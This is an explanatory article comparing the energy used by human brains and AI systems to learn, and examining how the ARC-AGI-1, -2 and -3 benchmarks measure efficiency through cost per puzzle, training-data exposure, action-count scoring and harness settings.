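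Altman is probably right about short text answers. In 2025 he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in 61 seconds and a whole body uses in 12 seconds. Many questions take a person longer than that to answer, so the person uses more energy than ChatGPT. The comparison is less favorable for AI agents, which may run for hours and use far more energy than a chatbot.

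TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* objected that Altman counted a person's training but not the model's. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't change the result much for chatbots. Ostrovsky estimates that a response to a 100-word message takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in less than two minutes.

Counting the training of both the human and the chatbot would even strengthen Altman's case. Suppose an adult works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. Spread over those 80,000 hours, the 17,500 kWh used in the first 20 years of life adds 219 watts to the 100 watts the body uses while working. One minute of the adult's work would then take 5.3 watt-hours, almost nine times as much as the chatbot's response.

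But very little of that food was for producing answers. Children would eat about as much if they never went to school, and adults eat about as much when a chatbot answers their questions for them. Training a model, however, adds to the world's energy use, and its developers could have avoided that. The question in New Delhi was about power plants and emissions, for which only the additional energy matters. Altman's 20 years of food are relevant to a different question, how much energy it takes to produce an intelligent system from the beginning.

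Other critics objected to the comparison itself. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, said he did not want a world that equates a piece of technology with a human being. A column in The Irish Times (2026) cited Altman's remarks as an example of how AI's advocates make the most persuasive arguments against it. These critics object to treating a childhood as energy spent to produce an adult, so counting the energy differently would not answer them.

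Altman's mention of evolution creates another problem for his argument. If human history counts as part of a person's training, it should also count as part of a model's, because models are trained on text that people wrote. Without that text, developing writing and mathematics from scratch would take much more than one training run.

### One training run, many copies

A model's training energy can be divided among its users, as its training text can. Training the Olmo 3 base model took as much energy as 432 brains use in 20 years, so if it had 432 users, each user's share would equal one brain's use over that time. Including all of the project's experiments raises the number of users needed to about 3,500. According to Ostrovsky, ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026. If a training run as large as Grok 4's were divided among that many people, each share would be 0.31 kWh,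 which a brain uses in about 15 hours.

This arithmetic treats one user of a model as equivalent to one educated adult, which makes the model look more efficient than it is. Some people ask a chatbot only a few questions a week. Developers also replace their models often, whereas an adult may use an education for 40 years. If Olmo stays in service for one year, it needs about 17,000 users, not 432, to match a brain's energy per year of use. This correction makes little difference for a model with a billion users.

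Copying a model's skills takes little energy because they are stored in a file. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, and anyone with a suitable computer can copy it in minutes. The copy has every skill the original had and needs no training.

Nobody can copy a skill directly from one person's brain to another's. A violinist's ability depends on the strengths of a huge number of connections in one particular brain. No instrument can measure them all, and even if one could, another brain has different connections and couldn't use the measurements directly. Teachers and books pass on descriptions of a skill, which make it much easier to learn, but each student's brain still has to change. If a million people take the same 100-hour course, their brains use a total of 2 GWh during it, more than the final training run for the Olmo base model.

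As with Llama 2's training text, sharing the result among many users can make a training run worthwhile without making the system a more efficient learner. Suppose one system needs ten times as much energy as another to learn the same skill, but has 100 times as many users. It will have used a tenth as much training energy per user, even though it is the less efficient learner.

### Charging the learner for evolution

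Evolution's energy use is much harder to estimate than a brain's. Researchers have instead estimated how much computation evolution would amount to, mostly to forecast how much computation it might take to build human-level AI.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to match the brain's performance at tasks. His estimates based on the brain's mechanisms mostly fell between 10^13 and 10^17. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent.

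Ajeya Cotra used this work in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation is needed to train a transformative AI. Her lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 FLOP, which is about 100 times the central estimate and at the top of the range.

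Cotra's evolution anchor counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals that lived between the first neurons and modern humans. She estimated that together they did about 10^25 FLOP per second for about 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP in total. This number is extremely uncertain. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) estimated that simulating the evolution of nervous systems in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10 percent of the weight in her forecast and the lifetime anchor 5 percent.

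Including evolution reverses the comparison. By the central estimate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times as much computation as a human upbringing, but it uses only one quadrillionth as much as evolution. At a trillion operations per joule, evolution's 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 18,000 years. But evolution was an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Most of that computation took place in tiny animals finding food, and a designer who wanted intelligence could have skipped much of it.

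The energy used by evolution also has to be divided somehow among the people it produced. If Altman's 100 billion people lived for 30 years on average, at 100 watts each, they used 2.6 × 10^15 kWh. Assigning that whole amount to every person alive today would count it 8 billion times. Dividing it among all 100 billion gives about 26,000 kWh each, which is the food energy for one 30-year life.

Carlsmith's range also makes it uncertain how a brain compares with a chip in operations per joule. At 20 watts and 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does 50 trillion operations per joule, which is 50 times as many as a chip that does a trillion. At 10^13 FLOP per second it does half as many as the chip, and at 10^17 it does 5,000 times as many. So the brain's low energy use could result from very efficient hardware, from needing fewer operations to learn, or from both.

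### Intelligence per watt and per joule

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several measures that combine energy and intelligence in one ratio. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divide a model's accuracy by the average power drawn by the chip it runs on. They put over a million questions to more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for a factor of 1.7.

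Power is a poor measure of energy use when systems run at different speeds. If a laptop chip draws 50 watts and takes 60 seconds to answer a question, and a data-center chip draws 500 watts and takes 2 seconds, the laptop chip has ten times the accuracy per watt when both answer correctly. But the laptop chip uses 3,000 joules and the data-center chip uses 1,000. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which improved 18-fold over the same period because newer chips were much faster.

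Both ratios are useful for choosing a model to run on a laptop, but they measure only the running of a trained model and don't count the energy used to train it. A model would get the same score whether its training took one kilowatt-hour or a billion.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a more theoretical version of the ratio, which divides power by intelligence, so lower is better. Intelligence is a weighted sum of scores on a fixed list of tasks, a simplified form of Legg and Hutter's measure. To find the lowest possible ratio, Perrier uses Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Perrier also assumes that intelligence can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of irreversible operations, such as erasures. Perrier acknowledges that it is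 unclear how generally this assumption holds.

The main ratio again covers only running a system, but one of the paper's theorems is about learning. It sets a limit on ΔI/ΔE, the intelligence a system gains per unit of energy it uses to change its own structure. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to a measure of learning energy. However, the published limit adds a term divided by time to a pure number, while ΔI/ΔE is in units per joule, so nobody could use it to calculate a limit without correcting the units.

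*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) counts the energy for training separately from the energy for running the trained system. It compares what a system has learned to a chemical catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up. In the paper's model, a system that contains n bits of information about a class of tasks can solve them at most about 2^n times as efficiently, so 10 bits allow at most about a 1,000-fold improvement. A table of stored answers doesn't count as a catalyst, because its advantage disappears as the class of tasks grows. Chollet's formula similarly gives no credit for a lookup table.

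The paper then gives a lower limit on how long a system must be in use before it saves as much energy as its training used. For example, Quill used 50 kWh to learn the card game and Petra used 0.01 kWh, but Quill uses 0.001 kWh per game and Petra uses 0.006 kWh. Quill therefore saves 0.005 kWh per game, and after about 10,000 games its savings equal the extra energy it used to learn.

Limits based on Landauer's principle are far too low to be informative about present-day training. At 16 bits per parameter, the Olmo base model's weights contain about 5 × 10^11 bits. Erasing that many bits at room temperature takes at least 1.5 billionths of a joule. The training run used 5.5 trillion joules, over 10^21 times as much. Training could in principle use far less energy without violating these limits, but they don't help determine which of two real systems learns more efficiently.

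The energy used per point of improvement on a test is a cruder but more practical measure, and it can be calculated from developers' own reports. In the Apertus project, preference training used at most 645 kWh and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average test score from 49.3 to 54.8 percent, so each percentage point took at most 117 kWh before overhead. A similar calculation for a student would require testing them before and after the 100-hour course and dividing the energy they used by their improvement. That energy could be anything from 0.03 kWh, if only changes to synapses are counted, to 10 kWh, if the whole body is counted.

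## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: the price of solving a puzzle

Prices for AI models are easier to find than energy figures. When ARC Prize (2025) began reporting efficiency alongside its test scores, it chose dollars per puzzle because it considered cost the most directly comparable measure between people and machines. Its puzzles come from the benchmarks ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019 as ARC, and ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025.

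### A puzzle and its hidden rule

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is an invented example:

| | Shapes on the black input grid | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A red shape of 2 cells and a blue shape of 4 | A row of 4 blue cells |
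| Example 2 | A green shape of 1 cell, a red shape of 2 and a yellow shape of 3 | A row of 3 yellow cells |
| Example 3 | A green shape of 5 cells and two separate blue shapes of 3 each | A row of 5 green cells |
| New input | An orange shape of 6 cells and three separate red shapes of 4 each | ? |

The answer is a row of 6 orange cells, because the rule is to take the largest shape and line up its cells. A solver might first guess that the most common color matters, which fits the first two examples but would give 6 blue cells in the third.

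*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that real puzzles have a median of three examples. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colors, and the solver gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, so the answers to old puzzles don't solve new ones. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children usually acquire before age four. It includes the ideas that a grid contains objects and that objects can be counted.

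In terms of Chollet's formula, this design keeps experience small and tries to give all solvers the same priors. Every solver gets the same three or so examples, so results can differ in success rate and computation used, but not in the number of examples. Cost per puzzle reflects that computation, which Chollet left out of his definition.

People can solve most of the puzzles. Two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested over 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The average score was 60 percent. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that the median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

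### The o3 result and its three prices

Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's model o3 had scored 75.7 percent on 100 private puzzles. o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

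o3 produced 6 separate solutions to each puzzle to reach that score. With 1,024 solutions per puzzle and about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 percent. The extra computation roughly halved its failure rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that 1,024 attempts came to about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

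OpenAI hadn't disclosed how o3 worked. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, with another model evaluating which were promising. If so, most of the computation went into finding the rule, and it makes sense to count that computation as part of learning, even though the model's weights stayed fixed.

The cost of the run was also uncertain, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. On the first day, ARC Prize put the cost of running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles at $6,677, as Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024). That run used 111 million tokens, which implies a price of $60 per million. In March 2025 ARC Prize began basing its estimate on the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thought this was closer to the true cost but called it "still a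 proxy", according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Ord (2025) pointed out that the price had risen tenfold, although critics of o3's cost had heard that it would soon fall. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed the basis of its estimate again, to the price of o3-pro.

The number of tokens stayed the same throughout, at about 335,000 per puzzle for the cheaper setting and 57 million for the expensive one:

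| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 solutions | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 solutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Later tests can't settle the question because OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. Every estimate of o3's cost per puzzle was higher than the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people.

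### Why ARC Prize began to count cost

A computer can solve some of these puzzles by trying combinations of simple operations, without anything people would call insight. If a program knows 100 operations, such as rotating the grid or recoloring a shape, there are 100 million possible sequences of four, and it can try them until one reproduces the examples. ARC Prize says that brute-force enumeration could reach up to 50 percent on ARC-AGI-1 years before o3.

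For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize removed the puzzles that programs had solved in a 2020 contest. It also began to publish a cost with every score, arguing that unlimited search could eventually solve any version of the test without showing intelligence. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per puzzle and leaves out runs that cost $10,000 or more in total. o3's 87.5 percent result is over that limit by any of the three cost estimates. Sherwood News reported in 2025 that the result had disappeared from the chart.

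ARC Prize's annual competition has a stricter limit. In 2025 each entry could use about $50 of computing on the contest platform Kaggle, with no internet access, so entrants couldn't call a large commercial model. The organizers offered a $700,000 grand prize to the first team to score above 85 percent within that limit, and winners had to publish their code.

Early systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI-2, whether they cost a lot or a little to run. ARC Prize estimated that o3's cheaper setting would score about 4 percent at $200 per puzzle. The winner of the 2024 competition scored 3 percent at $0.25, and GPT-4.5, which answers without a long chain of thought, scored 0 percent at $0.29.

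The human cost on the same chart was $17 per puzzle. Most of that was attendance fees, because ARC Prize paid testers $115 to $150 for coming and only $5 for each puzzle they solved. It thought the true figure was probably $2 to $5. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argued that machines had already become cheaper than people when GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 per puzzle. This is a ninth of the $17 figure but barely below the lower end of ARC Prize's estimate.

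### How fast the price fell

The 2025 competition attracted 1,455 teams, and none came near 85 percent. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24 percent at $0.20 per puzzle. Its system generated many artificial puzzles for training and used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples of each new puzzle before the network answers.

Commercial models scored higher and cost more. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6 percent at $2.20 per puzzle for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 31 percent at $0.81 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The company Poetiq raised Gemini's score to 54 percent with a better harness, the software around the model. According to The Decoder, the harness has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs it, corrects errors and combines several independent runs. This raised the cost 38-fold, to $31 per puzzle.

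Within about eight months, a single small model beat Poetiq's result at about one 775th of the cost. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that this Chinese model, dated July 31, 2026, scored 61.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.04 per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, it scored 89 percent at $0.02 per puzzle. Even by the lowest estimate, o3's 87.5 percent on that test had cost about 170,000 times as much.

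The best scores are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8. All three scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

### The 2026 competition

On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had scored above 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, compared with NVARC's 24 percent a year earlier. The systems ran offline, which shows that a solver no longer needs a commercial data center to run.

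*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of an agent work on a puzzle separately, writing and testing programs that might turn the inputs into the outputs. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers.

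The hardest part was fitting this system onto four L4 graphics chips and finishing within twelve hours. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up 352 gigabytes, but four L4s have only 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Frieder removed some of the model's "experts", blocks of weights that it uses only for some inputs, and stored the others at three bits per parameter. He then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. He also trained a small helper model to propose the next few tokens so that the large one could run faster. One of the final submissions also used weights from further reinforcement learning. Frieder found no single component that accounted for the score.

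These figures allow a rough energy comparison. Nvidia rates an L4 at 72 watts, so four of them use at most 3.5 kilowatt-hours in twelve hours. Case and Danger write that a competition run covers 240 puzzles, which gives about 14 watt-hours per puzzle for the chips alone. A person whose body uses 100 watts needs 3.8 watt-hours for a 2.3-minute attempt. Counting only the time spent on the puzzles, the chips use at most about four times as much energy as a person, and the machine scores much higher than the average tester.

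### Small systems that start with almost nothing

Most of the energy behind Frieder's entry went into training the language model before the contest. Some much smaller systems need no pretraining. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and starts with random weights for each puzzle. It searches for the shortest description of the examples, because a short description has probably captured the rule. It solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on a gaming graphics card, and 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

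CompressARC is one of the few systems whose total learning energy can be calculated. It runs on an RTX 4070 graphics card rated at 200 watts, so learning one puzzle takes up to 67 watt-hours. That is about 18 times what a person's body uses in a 2.3-minute attempt, but CompressARC starts without the decades of experience that a person brings to the puzzle.

Training on many puzzles at once is cheaper. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using both the training puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles. The 67 cents, which include training, come to less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The card, an RTX 5090 rated at 575 watts, would use at most 0.86 kilowatt-hours, or 2.2 watt-hours per puzzle. The same network scored only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports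 that a later network, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the 2026 public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with 76 million parameters, 1/2,300 as many as Frieder's model has.

Case and Danger's AlexNot has no neural network. It keeps a population of short programs, changes them at random and favors those that describe the examples most compactly. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on core knowledge such as counting and movement, guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 30 processor-seconds each, at a cost of $0.000035, which is over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Together the two systems scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard, so AlexNot evidently solves some puzzles that NVARC misses.

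AlexNot is cheap partly because its makers supplied knowledge that other systems have to learn. They could also study the public puzzles while writing the detectors, so its solo score is weaker evidence than a score on private puzzles would be. CompressARC has a milder version of the same problem, because its network has built-in assumptions about how grids work. Neither system's cost includes the work of designing it.

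### What a dollar measures

The price of solving a puzzle depends on how much computation a system uses, but also on the price of chips and electricity and the seller's profit margin. Estimates for the same o3 run therefore varied with OpenAI's prices. At the March 2025 price, even the cheaper o3 run would have cost about $20,000 for 100 puzzles, twice the leaderboard's limit. At the other two prices, it cost under $3,000 and qualified as efficient.

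For the same reason, the fall from $4,560 to $0.02 is only partly a gain in learning efficiency. Better methods contributed, but so did faster chips and competition between sellers, and the published prices don't show how much each contributed. Token counts avoid some of these problems. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. But a token takes much more computation in a large model than in a small one, so token counts are best for comparing settings of the same model.

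The dollar cost of solving a puzzle also includes little or none of the cost of training. A customer pays a small share through the price per token, but an entrant who downloads an open model pays none. Pretraining the Olmo 3 base model took about 1.5 million kilowatt-hours. A similar amount divided among 240 puzzles would be about 6,300 kilowatt-hours each, hundreds of thousands of times the 14 watt-hours used to solve one. Even if only a small share of that training energy should count toward the puzzles, leaving it all out gives a large pretrained model an enormous advantage over CompressARC on a chart meant to show efficiency.

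Cost per puzzle is still useful for detecting brute force. A tenfold error in o3's price hardly matters when one system costs thousands of dollars per puzzle and another costs a few cents. ARC Prize has since separated cost efficiency, which reflects computation, from action efficiency.

### Practice on similar puzzles

A model can practice on similar puzzles even when the test puzzles are private. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75 percent of the public training set. The rules allowed this, since Chollet and colleagues intended that set to teach core knowledge. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the practice had helped.

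Gemini 3 Deep Think provided evidence of wider exposure. ARC Prize gives models each grid as a table of digits, and its prompts don't include the benchmark's name or any colors. Gemini nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning, matching both digits to the correct ARC colors. A model that knew the ten colors but not which digit each one had would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It believes such data is helping models solve both versions of the benchmark, but can't say by how much or whether developers included it on purpose.

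Such exposure reduces what a solver has to learn from the three examples. If a model has practiced on so many puzzles that it knows 1,000 common rules, including "line up the cells of the largest shape", it needs only about 10 bits of information to choose among them, and the examples easily provide that much. A solver that has never met the rule has to construct it, which may take hundreds of bits. The practiced model, like Petra II with its extra card games, therefore deserves less credit for the same score under Chollet's formula. Practice also affects comparisons with ARC Prize's human testers, who needed none on ARC puzzles.

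Familiarity can't explain all of the progress, though. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, yet GPT-4o scored only 5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Reasoning models, test-time training and better search must have contributed a great deal. Chollet and colleagues also consider it real progress that models can now solve new puzzles in a domain they know well, which earlier models mostly could not.

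The scores are therefore good evidence that AI systems can solve new grid puzzles cheaply after extensive preparation, but much weaker evidence that they could learn an unfamiliar kind of puzzle as efficiently. Researchers could measure how much the preparation matters by training two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-style puzzles and one without, and comparing their scores. ARC Prize changed the test instead, building ARC-AGI-3 from hundreds of new games.

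## ARC-AGI-3: counting the actions needed to learn a new game

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games that come without instructions. Solvers have to gather their own examples by playing, whereas the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give every solver the same few examples. The score depends on how many moves a player needs to work out each game and win it.

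### Games without instructions

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Each game lets the player use some or all of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Players know which controls are available but not what the controls do or how to win.

Suppose a game opens with a blue square, three gray bars and an orange ring. The player presses a key, and the square moves left while the bars turn sideways. She steers the square into the ring, but nothing happens. After a dozen more moves, she realizes that the bars turn only when the square moves left, and that the ring ends the level only when all the bars are upright. The next level has two squares that move in opposite directions. In a few minutes, she has to discover the controls, a hidden rule and the goal, then apply what she has learned to a new situation.

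The real games have at least six levels each. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the test, lists ARC Prize's design rules, which ban numbers, letters, pictures of recognizable things and conventions such as green for "go". This takes away an advantage people had in Montezuma's Revenge, where they could recognize a key or a ladder.

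The designers also checked that the games differed enough. They considered two games too similar if a single program could win both and was less than half the combined length of separate programs for each. Except in the tutorials, they aimed for levels that random moves would complete at most once in 10,000 tries.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55 games and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and most of their rules are different.

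### How well people play

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a center in San Francisco. In 90-minute sessions, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and nobody could try the same game twice. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people had finished all its levels.

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. A typical person would not solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 (42 percent) of those attempts. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI later estimated from the published recordings that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

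### From actions to a score

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the median as the human baseline. An AI agent's score for the level is

(human baseline / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115 percent.

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25 percent. Without squaring it would get 50 percent, which ARC Prize considered too generous. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132 percent, but the explanation beside it gives 115.)

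The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 4.00 |
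| 5 | 5 | – | Not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent's score is 6.25/15, or 41.7 percent. A second cap prevents an agent from making up for missing levels by being very fast on the others. This agent completed levels worth 10 of the 15 points, so it could not have scored more than 66.7 percent. The total score is the average of the agent's scores on all games.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level. An agent therefore scores at least 4 percent on a level if it finishes within that limit and zero otherwise.

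People who got stuck on a level have no effect on its baseline. In the game that only 2 of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from those two. An agent that matches the baseline throughout therefore plays much better than the average tester, who would have failed to complete many levels.

### The change from second-best to median

The original baseline was the second-best player's performance on each level. ARC Prize changed this baseline after receiving nearly a million scorecards for the public games, and criticized the old one on two grounds.

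One was luck, because on at least one level players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. Among ten testers, a few will probably choose correctly by chance, so the second-best result partly reflects lucky guessing. Suppose ten people complete a level in 12, 14, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 30, 35 and 50 actions. The old baseline is 14. The new one is 24, because ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values. An agent that needs 24 actions would have scored 34 percent under the old rule and scores 100 percent under the new one.

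ARC Prize also found that a player could easily beat the baseline on every level except one and still score below 100 percent overall, because each level's score was capped at 100 percent. It raised the cap for each level to 115 percent. In a five-level game, an agent that scores 115 percent on the first four levels can now use almost 20 percent more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100 percent overall.

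ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI, though the effect on a single level can be much larger. The median is easier to defend as a baseline if the question is whether a machine learns like a person, since the second-best of ten people is unusually good or lucky. But using the median also makes it easier for an AI to qualify as "better than human".

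### What the action count leaves out

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A model's reasoning, tool use and retries before it submits a move don't count. People's thinking doesn't count either, but they had to stop after at most 30 minutes.

A model that can write software can replace moves with computation. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in an experimental setup called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes. It then added the rules of combat, modeled the patrols and used another program to check its predictions against the real game. It could test plans in its own copy of the game without using any actions. The human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

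The count also combines the actions a player spends learning how a level works with those needed to carry out the solution. Suppose people need 20 actions to understand a level and 180 to carry out the solution, for a total of 200. An agent that needs three times as many actions to understand the level uses 240 in total and scores 69 percent. If the solution took only 10 actions to carry out, the same agent would use 70 against a baseline of 30 and score 18 percent, even though it was equally slow to learn in both cases.

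ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions that a player who already understands each game would need. Subtracting that number from both the baseline and the agent's count would give a purer measure of learning.

### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

The best entry in a preview contest in the summer of 2025 was a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. It progressed mostly by trying a great many actions, and it scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. General models did much worse on the full test. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok 4.20 0.1.

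Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent on July 9. Two weeks later, Anthropic's model scored 30.2 percent and won five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a "Provider Adapter" that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

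ARC Prize and Faisal give the later scores:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In a run with the adapter at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6 percent overall and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. (The 99.9 percent run used the third-highest setting, "high".) On average, Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the baseline. The score doesn't reflect most of that lead, because an agent gets no extra credit beyond 115 percent.

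ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, and so to use more actions even once they could finish the games. Brute-force programs still do, but leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. If so, most of the differences between these models' scores come from how many levels they complete, and counting actions adds less information than ARC Prize had hoped.

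Astra invented a compact notation for each game, which may explain how it learned so efficiently. In its notes, for example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" described planned changes to two mechanisms on the screen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) considered Astra's approach a vindication but wrote that the key unknown was how robust the ability is.

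### The dispute over the harness

The harness determines what information carries over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness saves the text of the model's replies, which can include notes for later moves, but discards the private reasoning before each reply. The version OpenAI examined also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning to find where the models went wrong. OpenAI then attributed many of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to the harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other,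 called compaction, summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI attributed Sol's poor play to its having worked out each game afresh before every move. This is a serious objection to a test of learning, because a person who forgot all her reasoning after each key press would also play badly, and the human testers did not have this handicap.

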